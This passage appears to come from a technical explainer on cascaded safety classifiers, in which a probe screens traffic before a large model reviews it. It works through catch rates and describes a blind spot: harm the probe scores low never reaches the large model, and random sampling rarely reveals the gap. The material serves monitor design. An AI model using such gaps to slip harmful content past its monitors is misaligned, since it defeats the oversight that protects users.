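At the 5% threshold, the probe passes 93.6% of positive steps to the large model. If the large model recognised 90% of those, the cascade would catch 84% of all positive steps (0.936 × 0.90). That is more than the probe alone catches at the 1% threshold, and the large model would also reject many of the probe's false alarms.

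Anthropic's successor to the Constitutional Classifiers is a cascade of this kind, and it flags much less production traffic than the original system refused. Cunningham and colleagues changed other parts of the system too, so the cascade does not account for the whole improvement.

A cascade cannot catch harm that its first stage misses. When a developer adds a new kind of harm to the large model's policy, the probe that screens its traffic does not change. If conversations with the new kind of harm score low on the probe, they never reach the large model, and the new policy has no effect on them until the developer retrains the probe. An operator can look for such gaps by sending the large model a random sample of traffic, but harmful conversations are rare. If 100 in a million are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain one on average.
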